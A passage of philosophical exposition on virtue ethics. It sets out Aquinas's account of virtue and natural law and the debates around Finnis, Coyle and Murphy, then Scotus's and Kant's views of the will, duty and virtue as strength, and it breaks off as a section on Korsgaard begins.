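The Latin word *virtus* can mean strength as well as virtue. In *The Essence of a Virtue*, question 55 of the part of the *Summa* on human action, Aquinas starts from this wider meaning. We measure a man's strength by the most he can carry, for example a hundred pounds, even though he can also carry sixty. A virtue, in this wide sense, is the perfection of a power.

1. A power exists for the sake of its activity, as sight exists for seeing, so it is perfect when it is firmly set on that activity.
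2. Some natural powers are already set. Fire heats whatever is near it and cannot do anything else.
3. The powers that involve reason are not set in this way. Someone who can choose can choose many different things.
4. What sets such a power on one sort of act is a *habitus*, which translators usually call a habit.
5. So a human virtue is a habit, and one that leads to action.

"Habit" is a slightly misleading translation of *habitus*. Aquinas thinks people use a *habitus* when they want to, much as they use a skill, so an honest man can still tell a lie.

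These steps do not yet show that a virtue has to be good. Aquinas argues that the furthest a thing can reach must be good, because everything bad involves some defect. People do speak of a good thief, but he answers that they are using "good" metaphorically. He adds that a man who can hold a great deal of drink may have a lower power in excellent condition, but its excellence is not a *human* virtue because it is working against reason.

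This gives Aquinas a quick answer to the puzzle about the desperado's courage. He accepts a definition drawn from Augustine, on which a virtue is a good quality of the mind that nobody can use badly. A man may be proud of his virtue, but then he is thinking about it in the wrong way, not exercising it. The desperado uses his fearlessness to rob people, so it cannot be the virtue of courage. Hursthouse and Pettigrove reach the same conclusion, but Aquinas builds it into the definition. His answer therefore depends on what it means to work against reason.

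### Why virtue is natural

In *Vice and sin considered in themselves*, question 71, Aquinas argues that vice is contrary to human nature. He holds that a virtue disposes a thing well, in a way that suits its nature. A thing's nature is chiefly what makes it the kind of thing it is, and a rational soul is what makes us human. So whatever goes against reason goes against human nature, and a virtue is natural to us because it accords with reason.

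Foot asks what human beings need, given how they live. Aquinas's argument is shorter and relies on a single fact about us. His use of "natural" has little to do with instinct. He considers the objection that vice cannot be contrary to nature, because people get used to vice, and nothing can get used to what is contrary to its nature. A stone thrown upwards many times, for example, never starts to rise by itself. He replies that nature does not give us virtue fully formed. Virtue is like a second nature, which inclines us to what suits the nature we already have.

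Another objection is that most people have vices, and what is contrary to a thing's nature should be rare. Aquinas accepts that vice is common. He explains that human beings have a sensory nature as well as a rational one, and that more people follow the senses because we have to start with them, just as more people begin a piece of work than finish it. His explanation resembles Zhu Xi's attempt to blame envy on our physical make-up, but Aquinas has a clearer reason for favoring reason over the senses, since we share the senses with other animals and reason makes us human.

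The swindler is a problem for Aquinas, as he was for the function argument. Aquinas has to show that reason has a purpose and that the swindler gets that purpose wrong. Aquinas does this partly by describing how the virtues improve our different powers, and partly through his account of natural law.

### Four powers and their virtues

Like many writers before him, Aquinas treats four virtues as cardinal, or principal. In *The cardinal virtues*, question 61, he explains why there are four by matching each to a power it perfects.

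| Power | Virtue | What the virtue does |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, in deciding what to do | Practical wisdom (Aquinas's "prudence") | Makes reason's own decisions sound |
| The will | Justice | Gives other people what is due to them |
| The appetite for pleasant things | Temperance | Holds desire back when it urges us against reason |
| The appetite that deals with danger and difficulty | Courage (his "fortitude") | Steadies us when fear or hard work draws us away from what reason requires |

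Aquinas groups other virtues under these four. Some earlier writers treated the four as features of every virtue, so that each virtue would need some firmness and moderation. Aquinas prefers to treat them as distinct habits, each with its own subject matter, though he agrees that they help one another. For example, someone who can control a strong desire for pleasure will find it easier to hold back from a reckless fight.

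Justice differs from temperance and courage because it belongs to the will. Aquinas thinks that a power needs a virtue only when its nature is not enough, and that the will naturally seeks what reason presents as good. In question 56 he therefore argues that the will needs no virtue to seek the person's own good. Unruly desire or fear threatens that good, which is why temperance and courage belong to the appetites. But a neighbour's good lies beyond what the will is naturally fitted to pursue, and God's good lies beyond human nature itself. So the will needs justice to direct it towards other people, and charity, the love of God and of others for God's sake.

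John Duns Scotus, a theologian of the next generation, placed all the moral virtues in the will. He had some reason to, because people sometimes seem to neglect themselves without any strong passion. A man who calmly neglects his health because he can't be bothered to look after it seems to have something wrong with his will. Aquinas would have to find a hidden passion in him, such as a dislike of effort, or say that he has misjudged what is good for him.

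The argument helps answer the charge that eudaimonism is selfish. Aquinas is a eudaimonist, since he thinks all human action aims at a final happiness. But he also thinks a just person's will has become able to seek someone else's good as readily as her own. Being honest only for one's own benefit would not take justice, because the will can seek its own good without any virtue. It is less obvious why being able to seek other people's good makes a will better. Aquinas relies here on his view that reason recognises other people's good as worth pursuing, which he defends in his account of natural law.

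### Virtues from practice and virtues from God

The old definition of virtue that Aquinas adopts ends with the clause that God produces virtue in us "without us". Aquinas explains that this is true only of infused virtues, which God gives directly. Without this clause, the definition also fits acquired virtues, which people develop through practice, as Aristotle described.

Aquinas holds that human beings need infused virtues because their final happiness is to see God in the life after death, which they cannot achieve through practice. These virtues include faith, hope and charity, as well as infused forms of justice, courage and temperance. Infused and acquired temperance differ in more than their origin. Acquired temperance limits what a person eats so that he stays healthy and clear-headed, while infused temperance may lead him to fast for God's sake. An objector argues that when God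 gave sight to a man born blind, the man's eyes were like anybody else's, so a virtue should be the same whether it comes from God or from practice. Aquinas replies, in question 63, that God gave the man eyes for the ordinary act of seeing, whereas infused and acquired temperance have different acts.

Acquired and infused virtues also differ in how people lose them. One bad act does not destroy an acquired virtue, just as one good act does not create it. But a single mortal sin, one grave enough to destroy charity, also destroys the other infused virtues. Faith and hope may survive as habits, but they no longer count as virtues.

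Scholars disagree about how much acquired virtue is worth on this account. Miner (2018) argues that Aquinas keeps the last clause of the definition, and that only infused virtue is virtue in the full sense. Sean Coyle, a legal philosopher, agrees that Aquinas ranks infused virtue highest. But Aquinas would hardly say that the rest of the definition covers both kinds if he thought acquired honesty were a mere imitation of virtue. The acquired virtues are also the ones to compare with Aristotle's and Foot's, since a person can have them without religious belief.

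### The first precept and the goods

Aquinas defines a law as an ordering of reason for the common good, made and announced by someone responsible for a community. Baur explains in *Law and Natural Law* that this makes law essentially a matter of reason, not will, because only reason can direct actions to an end. Aquinas thinks that God governs the whole universe by a rational plan, which he calls the eternal law. According to Mark Murphy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised April 2025), other creatures follow this plan without choosing to, but humans can understand their part in it and act on it freely. This human share in the eternal law is the natural law, which consists of the basic principles of practical reason.

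In question 94, Aquinas says that the first precept of natural law is that "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided". He compares this with the principle that nobody can affirm and deny the same thing at once. We cannot prove that principle, because every proof relies on it. Likewise, everyone who acts aims at something he takes to be good, so reasoning about what to do has to begin there.

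Aquinas thinks that reason naturally recognises as good whatever we are naturally inclined towards, and these goods give the first precept its content. He sorts the inclinations into three levels. Like everything else that exists, we tend to preserve ourselves, so protecting human life belongs to the natural law. We share with other animals the inclination to mate and bring up young. As rational beings, we are also inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so natural law requires us to avoid ignorance and not to offend the people we have to live with.

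Aquinas says that our desires come under the natural law only so far as reason governs them, so these inclinations do not include everything people happen to want. This lets him answer the objection that some people are strongly inclined to be cruel, but it means that the inclinations alone do not tell us how reason should govern our desires.

In the next article, Aquinas asks whether the natural law requires every act of virtue. He answers that it does if we consider the acts simply as virtuous. Just as fire tends to give heat, a rational being tends to act according to reason, which is to act virtuously. But the natural law does not require every virtuous act if we consider particular kinds of act, because nature does not prompt us to do everything that virtuous people do. People discovered many of these acts by thinking about what helps them to live well. An act that is virtuous for one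 person may also be vicious for another whose circumstances differ.

Aquinas adds that the general principles are the same for everyone, but that conclusions about particular matters can have exceptions. For example, acting reasonably implies returning goods that somebody has left in one's keeping. This is usually right, but not if the owner wants them to attack one's country. Aquinas observes that adding conditions to the rule does not make it more reliable, since each new condition is another way it can fail. He nevertheless thinks some kinds of act are always wrong, including lying, adultery and killing the innocent.

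### Kind, end and circumstances

In question 18, *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, Aquinas judges a particular act by several things, the first being its object, which determines what kind of act it is. Using one's own property is a good kind of act, and taking someone else's is a bad kind. The kind depends on how the act relates to reason, not on the physical movements involved. Sex within marriage and adultery may be biologically the same and both result in a child, but Aquinas counts them as different kinds of act.

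The second is the act's circumstances, such as its time, place and amount. The third is its end, the further purpose for which the person does it. Giving money to the poor is good in kind, but someone who does it to be admired has a bad end. Stealing to give to the poor has a good end but is bad in kind. Aquinas counts an act as good without qualification only if it is good in all these respects, and a single defect is enough to make it bad. He illustrates this with a blind man who can walk but stumbles. The man's power to walk is real and good, but his walk goes wrong because it lacks something.

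This demanding standard can seem to lump very different acts together. A woman who feeds a hungry family partly because she likes being thanked has done something much better than a woman who robs them. Aquinas can agree, because he thinks an act with one defect may keep its other kinds of goodness. But calling both acts "bad" hides the difference, and most people would want to say that the first woman did the right thing with a mixed motive.

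None of these tests refers to what a virtuous person would do. In question 71 Aquinas argues that acts come before habits in goodness, since we call a habit good only because it leads to good acts. He explains both the act and the habit by the order of reason, whereas Hursthouse, in her first premise, explains a right act by reference to a virtuous person.

### Finnis and his critics

In 1965 the American philosopher Germain Grisez published a commentary on Aquinas's article on the first precept of natural law, and the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis built on it in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Grisez argued that the first precept states what makes any action intelligible and is not yet a moral command, so even a thief follows it when he steals to buy something he regards as good. For Finnis, practical reason begins by grasping certain basic goods, which he lists as life,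 knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and practical reasonableness, his name for practical wisdom.

Finnis thinks these goods are incommensurable, meaning that no instance of one is worth more than, less than or exactly as much as an instance of another. A life centred on scholarship and one centred on friendship can therefore both be good. Morality concerns how to pursue the goods reasonably. It forbids us to attack any of them directly or to favour some people arbitrarily over others, and the virtues are ways of pursuing the goods well. Finnis and Grisez have a strong argument for starting with the goods. Nobody can understand that it is wrong to harm a neighbour without first understanding what is good or bad for her.

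Coyle (2017), in *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics*, argues that this reverses Aquinas's view. Aquinas says that virtue is the chief human good, and that health and possessions are secondary goods we need in order to live virtuously. Most of Finnis's basic goods are of this secondary sort. The order of the *Summa* also counts against Finnis. Aquinas discusses happiness, human action and the virtues before he reaches law, and afterwards he spends another 189 questions on particular virtues and related matters. This would be a strange place for the article on the first precept if it were the foundation of his ethics.

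Coyle takes a better explanation from the American theologian Jean Porter. Medieval schools commonly discussed whether the natural law has one precept or many, and scholars had to reconcile the Stoics, the Roman lawyers, the Bible and Aristotle. Aquinas reconciles them by showing that they all rely on the ideas of a good and an end. He was harmonising earlier views and had no need to search for a foundation.

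Coyle also denies that precepts can replace virtues. In an example he takes from Aquinas, a person makes a large gift but badly wants to keep the money. The gift is a poor act of generosity with money, because generosity is supposed to moderate that desire. But if he gives it to a friend out of love, the difficulty shows how strong the friendship is. A precept such as "love your neighbour" helps a loving person understand what she is aiming at, but it is of little use to someone who has no love. Coyle compares a virtue to a rule of the common law, which judges restate in case after case without ever putting it fully into words.

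In 2015 Finnis replied to his critics that his book already covered the virtues, because it discusses justice and practical reasonableness at length. Coyle responds that for Aquinas nobody can have practical wisdom without the other moral virtues, which give a person the right ends to reason about.

Coyle is probably right about how Aquinas ranks the goods, but this doesn't refute the argument about the neighbour. A just person gives other people what is due to them, and much of that is safety, property and truthful answers. If these did people no good, justice would have little point. Virtue may therefore be the best thing in a human life even though we have to mention other goods to explain what the virtues are. Finnis need not treat virtue as a mere tool, since practical reasonableness is on his list of goods, but he cannot easily accommodate Aquinas's claim that it ranks above the rest.

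### From goods to right action

A robber who kills for money may want it for his children's education, which is a good end. Natural law theorists therefore have to explain how pursuing a good can be wrong. Murphy distinguishes three ways to explain this.

The first approach is to find a master rule from which others follow. In his later work, Finnis says that Aquinas's master rule is to love one's neighbour as oneself. Grisez's version is to choose only what is compatible with willing "integral human fulfillment", roughly the flourishing of all people in every basic good. The robber plainly breaks both rules. But Murphy asks how we know that such a rule is correct. Grisez argues that a first principle of morality must guide people towards a complete human community, but somebody who doubts the rule will doubt that as well.

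The second way tests a moral rule by whether it excludes only defective choices, meaning choices that presuppose something false about the basic goods. Finnis used this method in 1980 to argue that it is always wrong to intend to destroy an instance of a basic good. Someone who destroys it for no reason treats it as worthless, which it isn't. Someone who destroys it to obtain another good supposes that the other is worth more, which is false if the goods are incommensurable. Finnis concludes that murder is always wrong because it attacks life, and that lying is always wrong because it attacks knowledge.

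This argument needs fewer moral assumptions than the master rule, but its inference from incommensurability is doubtful. Finnis allows a student to give up music for medicine without supposing that medicine is worth more. So a person can apparently choose one good over another without ranking them, and a man who lies to a murderer to save a friend may not be making a false comparison. Finnis can answer that neglecting a good differs from attacking it, which may well be true, but then the ban on attacking goods needs its own defence.

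Murphy calls the third way the virtue approach. Its defenders think that no master rule or method can identify which responses to the goods are defective, and that we must rely on the insight of a practically wise person. If she never lies because she sees that lying is a bad response to the good, we can conclude that the natural law forbids lying. Murphy points out that supporters of the other two approaches need not reject this. If they trust a wise person's judgement in particular cases, they can also learn general rules from the pattern of her judgements.

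The first two approaches include a theory of virtue but are not virtue ethics, because they explain right action by goods and rules and treat a virtue as a settled readiness to act on them. The third looks like virtue ethics, but whether it is depends on why we consult the wise person. In Murphy's description she sees that lying is a defective response, so it would have been defective without her. In Copp and Sobel's terms she is a telescope, because she detects a defect that is already there. The approach would be virtue ethics only if her judgement helped to make the response defective, and a natural lawyer who accepted that would have trouble explaining how the goods themselves set the standard.

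Aquinas is harder to classify. If Coyle is right, Aquinas's whole ethics concerns the virtues and explains a good life partly through them, which meets half of the usual definition of virtue ethics. But Aquinas also explains the virtues through reason and the perfection of our powers, and he judges acts by their kind, end and circumstances. Virtue has a larger place in his ethics than in Finnis's, but it is not the source of right and wrong.

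### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Critics accuse natural law theorists of doing this when they conclude that people ought not to cheat one another from the fact that people are inclined to live in society.

Grisez and Finnis deny that they derive anything of the kind. They hold that the first precept is already about what *is to be done*, so practical reasoning never has to start from a bare fact. A curious child who thinks about why she asks so many questions can grasp directly that knowledge is worth having, without inferring it from observations of curious children. Murphy calls this view inclinationism, and it fits Aquinas's claim that the first precepts are self-evident. Its weakness is that people seek power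 and prestige as persistently as they seek beauty, yet natural law theorists leave those two off their lists of basic goods. Finnis may reply that we can see the difference by reason, but then he has no further argument for someone who disagrees.

Other natural lawyers are derivationists. They think we can study human nature and its capacities to work out what completes a human being and is therefore good for one. Hume's complaint about moving from "is" to "ought" shows at most that they need a premise connecting facts about human nature to claims about what is good. Murphy calls such a premise a bridge truth. An example is that whatever completes a thing according to its nature is good for it. But a critic may reject this premise, and it is not obvious what counts as completion, since human beings can also develop a great talent for deceit. Derivationism is also hard to reconcile with the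 claim that everybody knows the basic principles, because few people have studied such arguments.

Murphy recommends using both methods, so that each can correct the other. What we grasp directly about friendship or knowledge may help us link facts about human nature to claims about what is good, and studying human nature may give us a reason, other than distaste, to leave power off the list of goods. He also thinks that Finnis's side cannot reject derivation altogether, because if human nature explains why certain things are good for us, it should be possible in principle to reason from our nature to those goods. Combining the methods is sensible, but each then depends on the other, so the combination gives no reason for confidence to a critic who trusts neither.

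Porter argues in *Nature as Reason* (2005) that knowledge of the natural law develops over time, and that comparing the social arrangements of many cultures can give us starting points for judging proposed norms. Her historical approach uses more facts than most natural lawyers consider. But slavery was once common in many societies, so agreement among cultures cannot be the final test of a norm.

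Even if keeping the purse would be a bad response to human goods, that may not explain why the finder *owes* it to the stranger to give it back. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that an act is a moral obligation only if somebody has the standing to demand it. Most natural lawyers would say that God holds us to the natural law, and Aquinas thought that a bad conscience was one of God's penalties for breaking it. Murphy suggests that natural lawyers could also say that other people hold us to it, since human beings naturally live in communities. He admits that they would then need to explain what gives our neighbours the right to demand this.

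### The returned purse

In question 66 of the next part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that someone who picks up a thing its owner has not given up, intending to return it, is not a thief. It seems to follow that if the frightened man picked up the purse meaning to keep it, and decided to return it only after noticing a face at a window, he was briefly a thief. Grisez adds in *Living a Christian Life* that finders should return a lost item to its owner if they can easily do so.

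Giving the purse back was therefore good in kind, and nothing was wrong with the time or place. His end was to protect himself. Aquinas's example of giving to the poor in order to be admired suggests that his end could make the act bad, but wanting to stay out of trouble is not a bad end in the way vanity is. It is more natural to say that he did what justice requires without acting from justice.

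For Aquinas, the will can seek a person's own good without any virtue. The man who returned the purse for his own benefit was seeking his own good, which happened to require giving it back. An honest man would have been seeking the stranger's good. The self-controlled passer-by, who gave the purse back after a struggle, did will the right thing, but his appetites pulled against it.

A man who is honest with his own people but robs outsiders is a hard case for Aquinas. Aquinas bases the precept to avoid offending those with whom one has to live on our inclination to live in society, and a man could keep that precept and still rob strangers. He mentions Julius Caesar's report that the Germans saw nothing wrong in robbery, though Caesar was describing robbery outside the borders of their tribe. Aquinas says they failed to recognise something the natural law plainly forbids, because passion,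 bad custom or a bad natural disposition can corrupt reason. He may be right about them, but the inclination to live in society is not enough to show that their reason was corrupt and not merely narrower than his, since the Germans had that inclination too.

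## Scotus, Kant and Korsgaard: the will and rational agency

It is hard to explain why robbing strangers is wrong by appealing to human inclinations. Some philosophers ground virtue in the will, or in reason itself, rather than in human nature or happiness. They hold that honesty would be a virtue even if honest people were no happier than thieves.

### Two inclinations

Around 1300, John Duns Scotus placed all the moral virtues in the will, where Aquinas had placed only some. His main concern was freedom. For Aquinas, the will is an appetite for whatever reason presents as good, and it always ultimately aims at happiness. A person is free because many different things are good, so her reason may recommend one today and another tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, Scotus thought a free person must be able to choose otherwise at the very moment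 of choosing, not only later, when her reason presents something else.

Scotus therefore gave the will two inclinations, a distinction he took from Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury. The inclination to advantage draws a person towards her own happiness, and the inclination to justice draws her towards what is right, whether or not it benefits her. Scotus imagines an angel that has reason but only the inclination to advantage. It would want its own good as much as possible and be unable to hold back, so nobody could blame it for being selfish. Human beings can hold back because they can also care about justice.

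Having two inclinations does not by itself make anyone free. A dog that wants both to eat and to please its owner may follow the stronger desire. Scotus has to add that the will chooses between its inclinations, and that power of choice then seems to explain most of our freedom. But the inclination to justice matters, because without it a person would have only her own good to choose.

Aristotle defined virtue as a state concerned with choice, and Scotus thought that only the will chooses. He concluded that courage and temperance belong to the will and not to the appetites. Practice can train the appetites to obey more readily, but the result is not strictly virtue. *The Question of the Subject of Moral Virtues in the Ordinatio* describes Scotus's view as contrary to the common opinion of his predecessors. *The transformation of the doctrine of moral virtue* argues that it also seriously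 weakens the role of virtue in moral perfection. If the will can always choose either way, virtue makes right choices easier but is not what makes them right, since a person can choose rightly without virtue and wrongly with it.

Scotus cannot explain what justice requires by appealing to what completes a human life. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, God could have created human beings with the same nature and given them different commands. We have a duty to honour our parents but not our cousins because God willed it, just as he willed that there be elephants but no unicorns. God may have had reasons, but they do not fully explain his choice. Other scholars find Scotus's view less arbitrary, and think the inclination to justice draws us to love things for the worth they already have. If the first reading is right, Scotus explains how we can obey a moral law that does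 not serve our happiness, but the only explanation of why that law favours honesty is that God chose it.

### A good without limitation

Immanuel Kant also separated morality from happiness, but he thought that reason could supply the moral law. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) begins with the claim that only a good will is good "without limitation". Intelligence, courage, wealth, health and even happiness can all do harm in someone with a bad will. The self-control that ancient philosophers praised makes a villain more dangerous and also more abominable. Kant can therefore accept the common remark that courage makes a desperado worse, which for him shows that courage, as a quality of temperament, is not yet a moral quality. A good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything, provided the person has done everything in her power and not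 merely wished.

Cureton and Hill, in *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, read this as a claim about choice, that a person should never knowingly do wrong for the sake of anything else. A candidate who correctly judges that it would be wrong to steal ballots should not steal them for power or fame, or even to help the poor. But a person with a good will would fight to save innocent people if that were the right thing to do, rather than let them die to avoid using violence herself.

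Foot's point about "good dentist" seems to count against Kant, because she and Geach thought that nothing is simply good, only good *as* something. Deligiorgi (2019), in *Moral Natural Norms*, accepts that Kant is looking for something good as such. She answers that he uses the notion of duty to give the idea a definite content, because most people understand what it is to do the right thing just because it is right. This shows that the idea is not empty, but Foot also thinks that moral goodness belongs to the will, so she could agree and still deny that this goodness must be the same for every rational being.

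Kant knows that his claim about the good will may sound like a fantasy, and he supports it with an argument that starts like Aristotle's function argument but reaches a very different conclusion. He assumes that nature gives living things only the abilities best suited to their purposes. If the purpose of reason were happiness, reason would be poorly suited to it, because instinct would have led us to happiness more surely, and highly cultivated people often envy those who live more simply. Kant concludes that reason exists to produce a good will. Few people now accept his assumption about nature, and reason may serve happiness better than instinct does when circumstances keep changing. But Kant does not depend on this argument, because he also argues from what ordinary people already believe about duty.

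### How Kant tests an act

Kant calls a command a hypothetical imperative if it depends on something the person wants. For example, "Practise every day if you want to play the violin" gives no reason to someone who has lost interest in the violin. He thinks moral commands are categorical imperatives, which apply whatever a person wants, so someone who no longer wants what honesty brings still has a duty not to lie.

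Kant argues that the content of morality therefore cannot come from any particular thing people want, including happiness. Everyone wants happiness, but nobody can say exactly what would bring it. A man who wishes for a long life, for example, might find it a long misery. If we leave out everything that people happen to want, all that remains is the idea of a law that holds for everyone. So a person should act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and a full statement of it includes the action, the circumstances and the purpose.

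Many readers doubt the last step because, although it may follow that we must obey whatever laws hold for all rational beings, Kant still has to show that those laws are the ones that pass his test. He thinks people use the test in ordinary life without putting it into words. His best-known example is a man who needs money and can get it only by making a promise he will not keep.

1. The man states his maxim: when he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will.
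2. He imagines this maxim as a law of nature, so that everybody who believes he is short of money does the same.
3. He asks whether he could still get money in this way. He could not, because nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them.
4. He therefore cannot will both his maxim and a world in which everyone acts on it.
5. So making the promise is wrong.

Kant objects that a man who makes a false promise is making an exception for himself, because he needs other people to keep their promises for his own to work. The objection does not depend on one false promise destroying everyone's trust. Kant thinks that whenever we look honestly at something we have done wrong, we find that we wanted the opposite of our maxim to remain the general rule, with an exception for ourselves.

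A maxim can also fail because a person cannot will that everyone follow it. Kant's example is a prosperous man who takes nothing from others but refuses to help anybody in trouble. The human race could survive if everyone lived like this, so such a world is possible. But the man cannot will it, because he may some day need help himself and would have no hope of getting it. From this Kant derives a "wide" duty to help, which leaves people some freedom over whom to help and how much. The borrower breaks a "perfect" duty, which allows no exceptions to suit a person's wishes.

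The result of the test depends on how one states the maxim. Suppose a woman does her shopping early on Mondays because the shops are empty then. If everyone did this, the shops would be full, so her maxim seems to defeat itself like the borrower's, although she is doing nothing wrong. Kant's defenders can say that her real principle is to avoid crowds, and that everyone could follow that. This is sensible, but the borrower could also say that his real principle is to get out of trouble. It is hard to choose the right description without already knowing which features of the act matter morally.

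Kant also stated the categorical imperative as a command to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The borrower breaks this command because the lender would not agree to the loan if he knew the borrower's purpose. Allen Wood points out in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork* that when Kant later set out our ethical duties in detail, he based only the duty to help others on universal law and derived the other fifteen from the idea of humanity as an end.

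### Virtue as strength

Kant gave his fullest account of virtue in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In its introduction, translated into English as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he defines virtue as the strength of a person's maxims in fulfilling duty. He argues that we know how strong something is only by the obstacles it can overcome, and that the obstacles to duty are our own desires and feelings.

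Virtue is therefore more than a good will. As Cureton and Hill explain, someone may be generally committed to putting duty before self-love and still give in to temptation on a particular occasion, because her will is good but weak. Virtue is the strength that would prevent this. Kant thinks that nobody has it completely but everyone has a duty to work towards it, and that virtue is always in progress yet always starts from the beginning.

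This strength is a single quality, but there are many virtues because we can apply it to many ends. Kant argues that some ends are also duties. He reasons that every action has an end, and if all ends were optional, every command would depend on what a person happened to want, so there would be no categorical imperative. The argument shows that Kant's theory needs required ends as well as rules about acts, though it will not persuade a critic who doubts that there are any categorical imperatives.

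Kant names two such ends, our own perfection and other people's happiness. He denies that our own happiness and other people's perfection could take their place. We all already want our own happiness, and he thinks a duty must be something we could be reluctant to do. Another person's moral perfection consists in choosing her own ends according to her own idea of duty, which nobody can do for her. He also points out that one person can force another to do something but not to make it his end. A court can make a man pay his debts, but only he can make himself care about his creditors, so caring about them is a matter of virtue.

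The particular virtues are commitments to ends like these. According to Cureton and Hill, a generous person makes other people's happiness one of her ends, does so from duty, and organises her choices around it. A grateful person aims to honour those who have been kind to her. Kant does not think that having one of these virtues requires having all the others, so he asks less than Hursthouse on this point.

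Because virtue depends on maxims, Kant rejects Aristotle's doctrine of the mean. The doctrine places good management of money between wastefulness and avarice. Kant takes this to imply that one could reach it by spending a little less than the spendthrift or a little more than the miser. He objects that the two act on different principles, since the miser wants to possess money without enjoying it, while the spendthrift wants to use it without keeping any for later. This criticism is a little unfair to Aristotle, who never meant the mean to be a point on a scale of spending. The familiar complaint that the doctrine does not specify where the mean lies, which Kant also makes, is stronger.

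Kant also denies that virtue is merely a habit of doing good acts, because a habit might not survive a new temptation and someone who acts from habit alone is no longer choosing. Louden (1986), in *Kant's Virtue Ethics*, observes that this criticism does not apply to Aristotle, whose virtues involve a rational principle and are not mechanical. But the criticism raises a difficulty for Kant, who thinks we build moral strength through practice. If practice leaves a person so firmly disposed to act well that she no longer has to think about it, Kant has to explain how she still adopts her maxims freely. *Kant's Conception of Moral Strength* tries to explain this through Kant's account of self-control.

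### Virtue ethics or a theory of duty?

*Are Virtue Ethics and Kantian Ethics Really So Very Different* reports that some of Kant's critics think the *Groundwork* presents virtue as hostile to the ethical life. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who helped revive interest in the virtues, complained that Kant had reduced morality to little more than obedience to rules. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill replied in "Kant After Virtue" that Kant offers "primarily an ethic of virtue rather than an ethic of rules".

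O'Neill's case depends on reading a maxim as an underlying intention that guides many smaller ones, whereas most readers take it to be the intention behind a particular act. A host who wants to make a guest feel welcome may offer him a beer, ask him to choose some music and show him the vegetable garden. Each of these acts has its own intention, but the host's maxim is to make him welcome. O'Neill supports this reading with Kant's view that we never know for certain whether our acts have real moral worth, although we usually know what we specifically intend. She adds that an absent-minded person may act without any specific intention, whereas Kant thinks that everyone who acts has a maxim. If a maxim is an underlying intention, a test of maxims is largely a test of what kind of person someone is.

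Louden accepts only part of this. O'Neill says that people remain free to change their underlying intentions and need not hold them for long, but nobody can become courageous in a day just by deciding to. Some of Kant's own examples also count against her, since the borrower's maxim concerns only an emergency that may never happen.

Louden finds better support for O'Neill's conclusion in the ends we have a duty to adopt, because these shape a whole life. Kant says that without duties to ourselves we would have no duties at all. In Louden's example of a student loan, the bank can hold a borrower to the contract, but she will recognise a duty to pay only if she also regards herself as bound to obey the law. The duty to cultivate a virtuous character is the most important part of the duty to perfect oneself, so Louden gives it a central place in Kant's ethics.

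He nevertheless concludes that Kant is not simply a virtue ethicist, because Kant defines a good will by respect for the moral law, and virtue by the strength to maintain that respect. Robert Johnson, who objected to Hursthouse with the example of the reforming liar, also answered no in his 2008 essay "Was Kant a Virtue Ethicist?". O'Neill later gave up her claim, arguing that Kant's basic notion is the morally worthy principle, which can guide institutions as well as people's characters.

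Kant would not fit in Hursthouse's row of the table even if we said that an act is right if and only if a perfectly rational will would choose it. Kant thinks that a perfectly rational or "holy" will has no temptations and therefore no duties. It would never write down its lies or avoid the ice-cream aisle, so it would be an even worse guide for the liar than Hursthouse's virtuous person. Kant can explain what the liar should do without mentioning an ideal person, because everyone has a duty to improve. Kant's virtuous person is also still improving, so she may keep a list of her lies too.

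By the usual definition, Kant has a theory of virtue but not a virtue ethics, because he defines virtue as strength in doing one's duty. Virtue is still important to him, because a person can obey her country's laws out of fear, but to satisfy the whole moral law she must also try to become someone who acts from respect for it.

### Is Kant's virtuous person only self-controlled?

If virtue is strength against one's own desires, Kant's virtuous person looks like Aristotle's self-controlled man. The *Groundwork* encourages this impression. Kant describes a man who enjoys making others happy and says that his kind acts deserve praise but have no true moral worth. Then grief leaves the man unable to feel anything for other people. He helps someone anyway, only because it is his duty, and his act has moral worth for the first time. The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked this by suggesting that anyone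 who liked his friends should learn to despise them, so that he could help them with aversion, as duty required.

Louden replies that Kant was isolating one motive from another. When a man both enjoys helping and thinks it his duty, we cannot easily tell which moves him. Taking away the enjoyment lets us see the motive of duty, but it doesn't follow that enjoying the act would spoil it. Kant says elsewhere that we should cultivate a cheerful heart, and that being happy in doing one's duty is a sign of genuine virtue. Louden thinks Kant could therefore agree with Foot that someone with no desire to run away may be braver than someone who has one, provided that the first has trained her feelings to agree with reason.

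Kant's remarks about love support this reading. He thinks nobody can have a duty to *feel* love, because we cannot love at will, but we do have a duty to help. He adds that someone who often helps people, and sees that it does them good, eventually comes to love them. The "apathy" he thinks virtue requires is also compatible with feeling, since it means that respect for the moral law is stronger than all a person's other feelings together. He mocks the "fantastically virtuous" man who finds a duty at every step and worries about whether to drink beer or wine.

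But these feelings do not make anyone virtuous. Cureton and Hill explain that we do not choose many of our feelings, so they do not show what we have chosen to make of ourselves. Someone who feels no sadness when she sees innocent people suffer may well lack a real commitment to their happiness, but the missing feeling is only a sign of that fault. Cureton and Hill count this as an advantage over Aristotle, since becoming good does not depend on being born with a warm temperament or having had good teachers. Many people will hesitate to accept this, because if a man visits a sick friend only out of duty, the friend has some reason to be disappointed, even if the man did not choose to be cold.

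Kant need not say that a virtuous person is always struggling, since the strength of a will lies in what it *can* overcome, just as a strong woman remains strong when she has nothing to lift. His real difference from Aristotle is that he is more cautious about how secure this strength can be. He thinks that human beings always have desires that could turn against duty, so nobody becomes so good that she can stop governing herself.

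### Korsgaard: acting as one person

In the *Groundwork*, Kant first works out what the categorical imperative would require and admits that he has not yet proved that there is one. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to prove that there is in *Self-Constitution* (2009), by asking what it takes to act at all.

1. Some standards belong to the very idea of a thing. Houses are for shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is bad as a house, whatever anyone feels about it.
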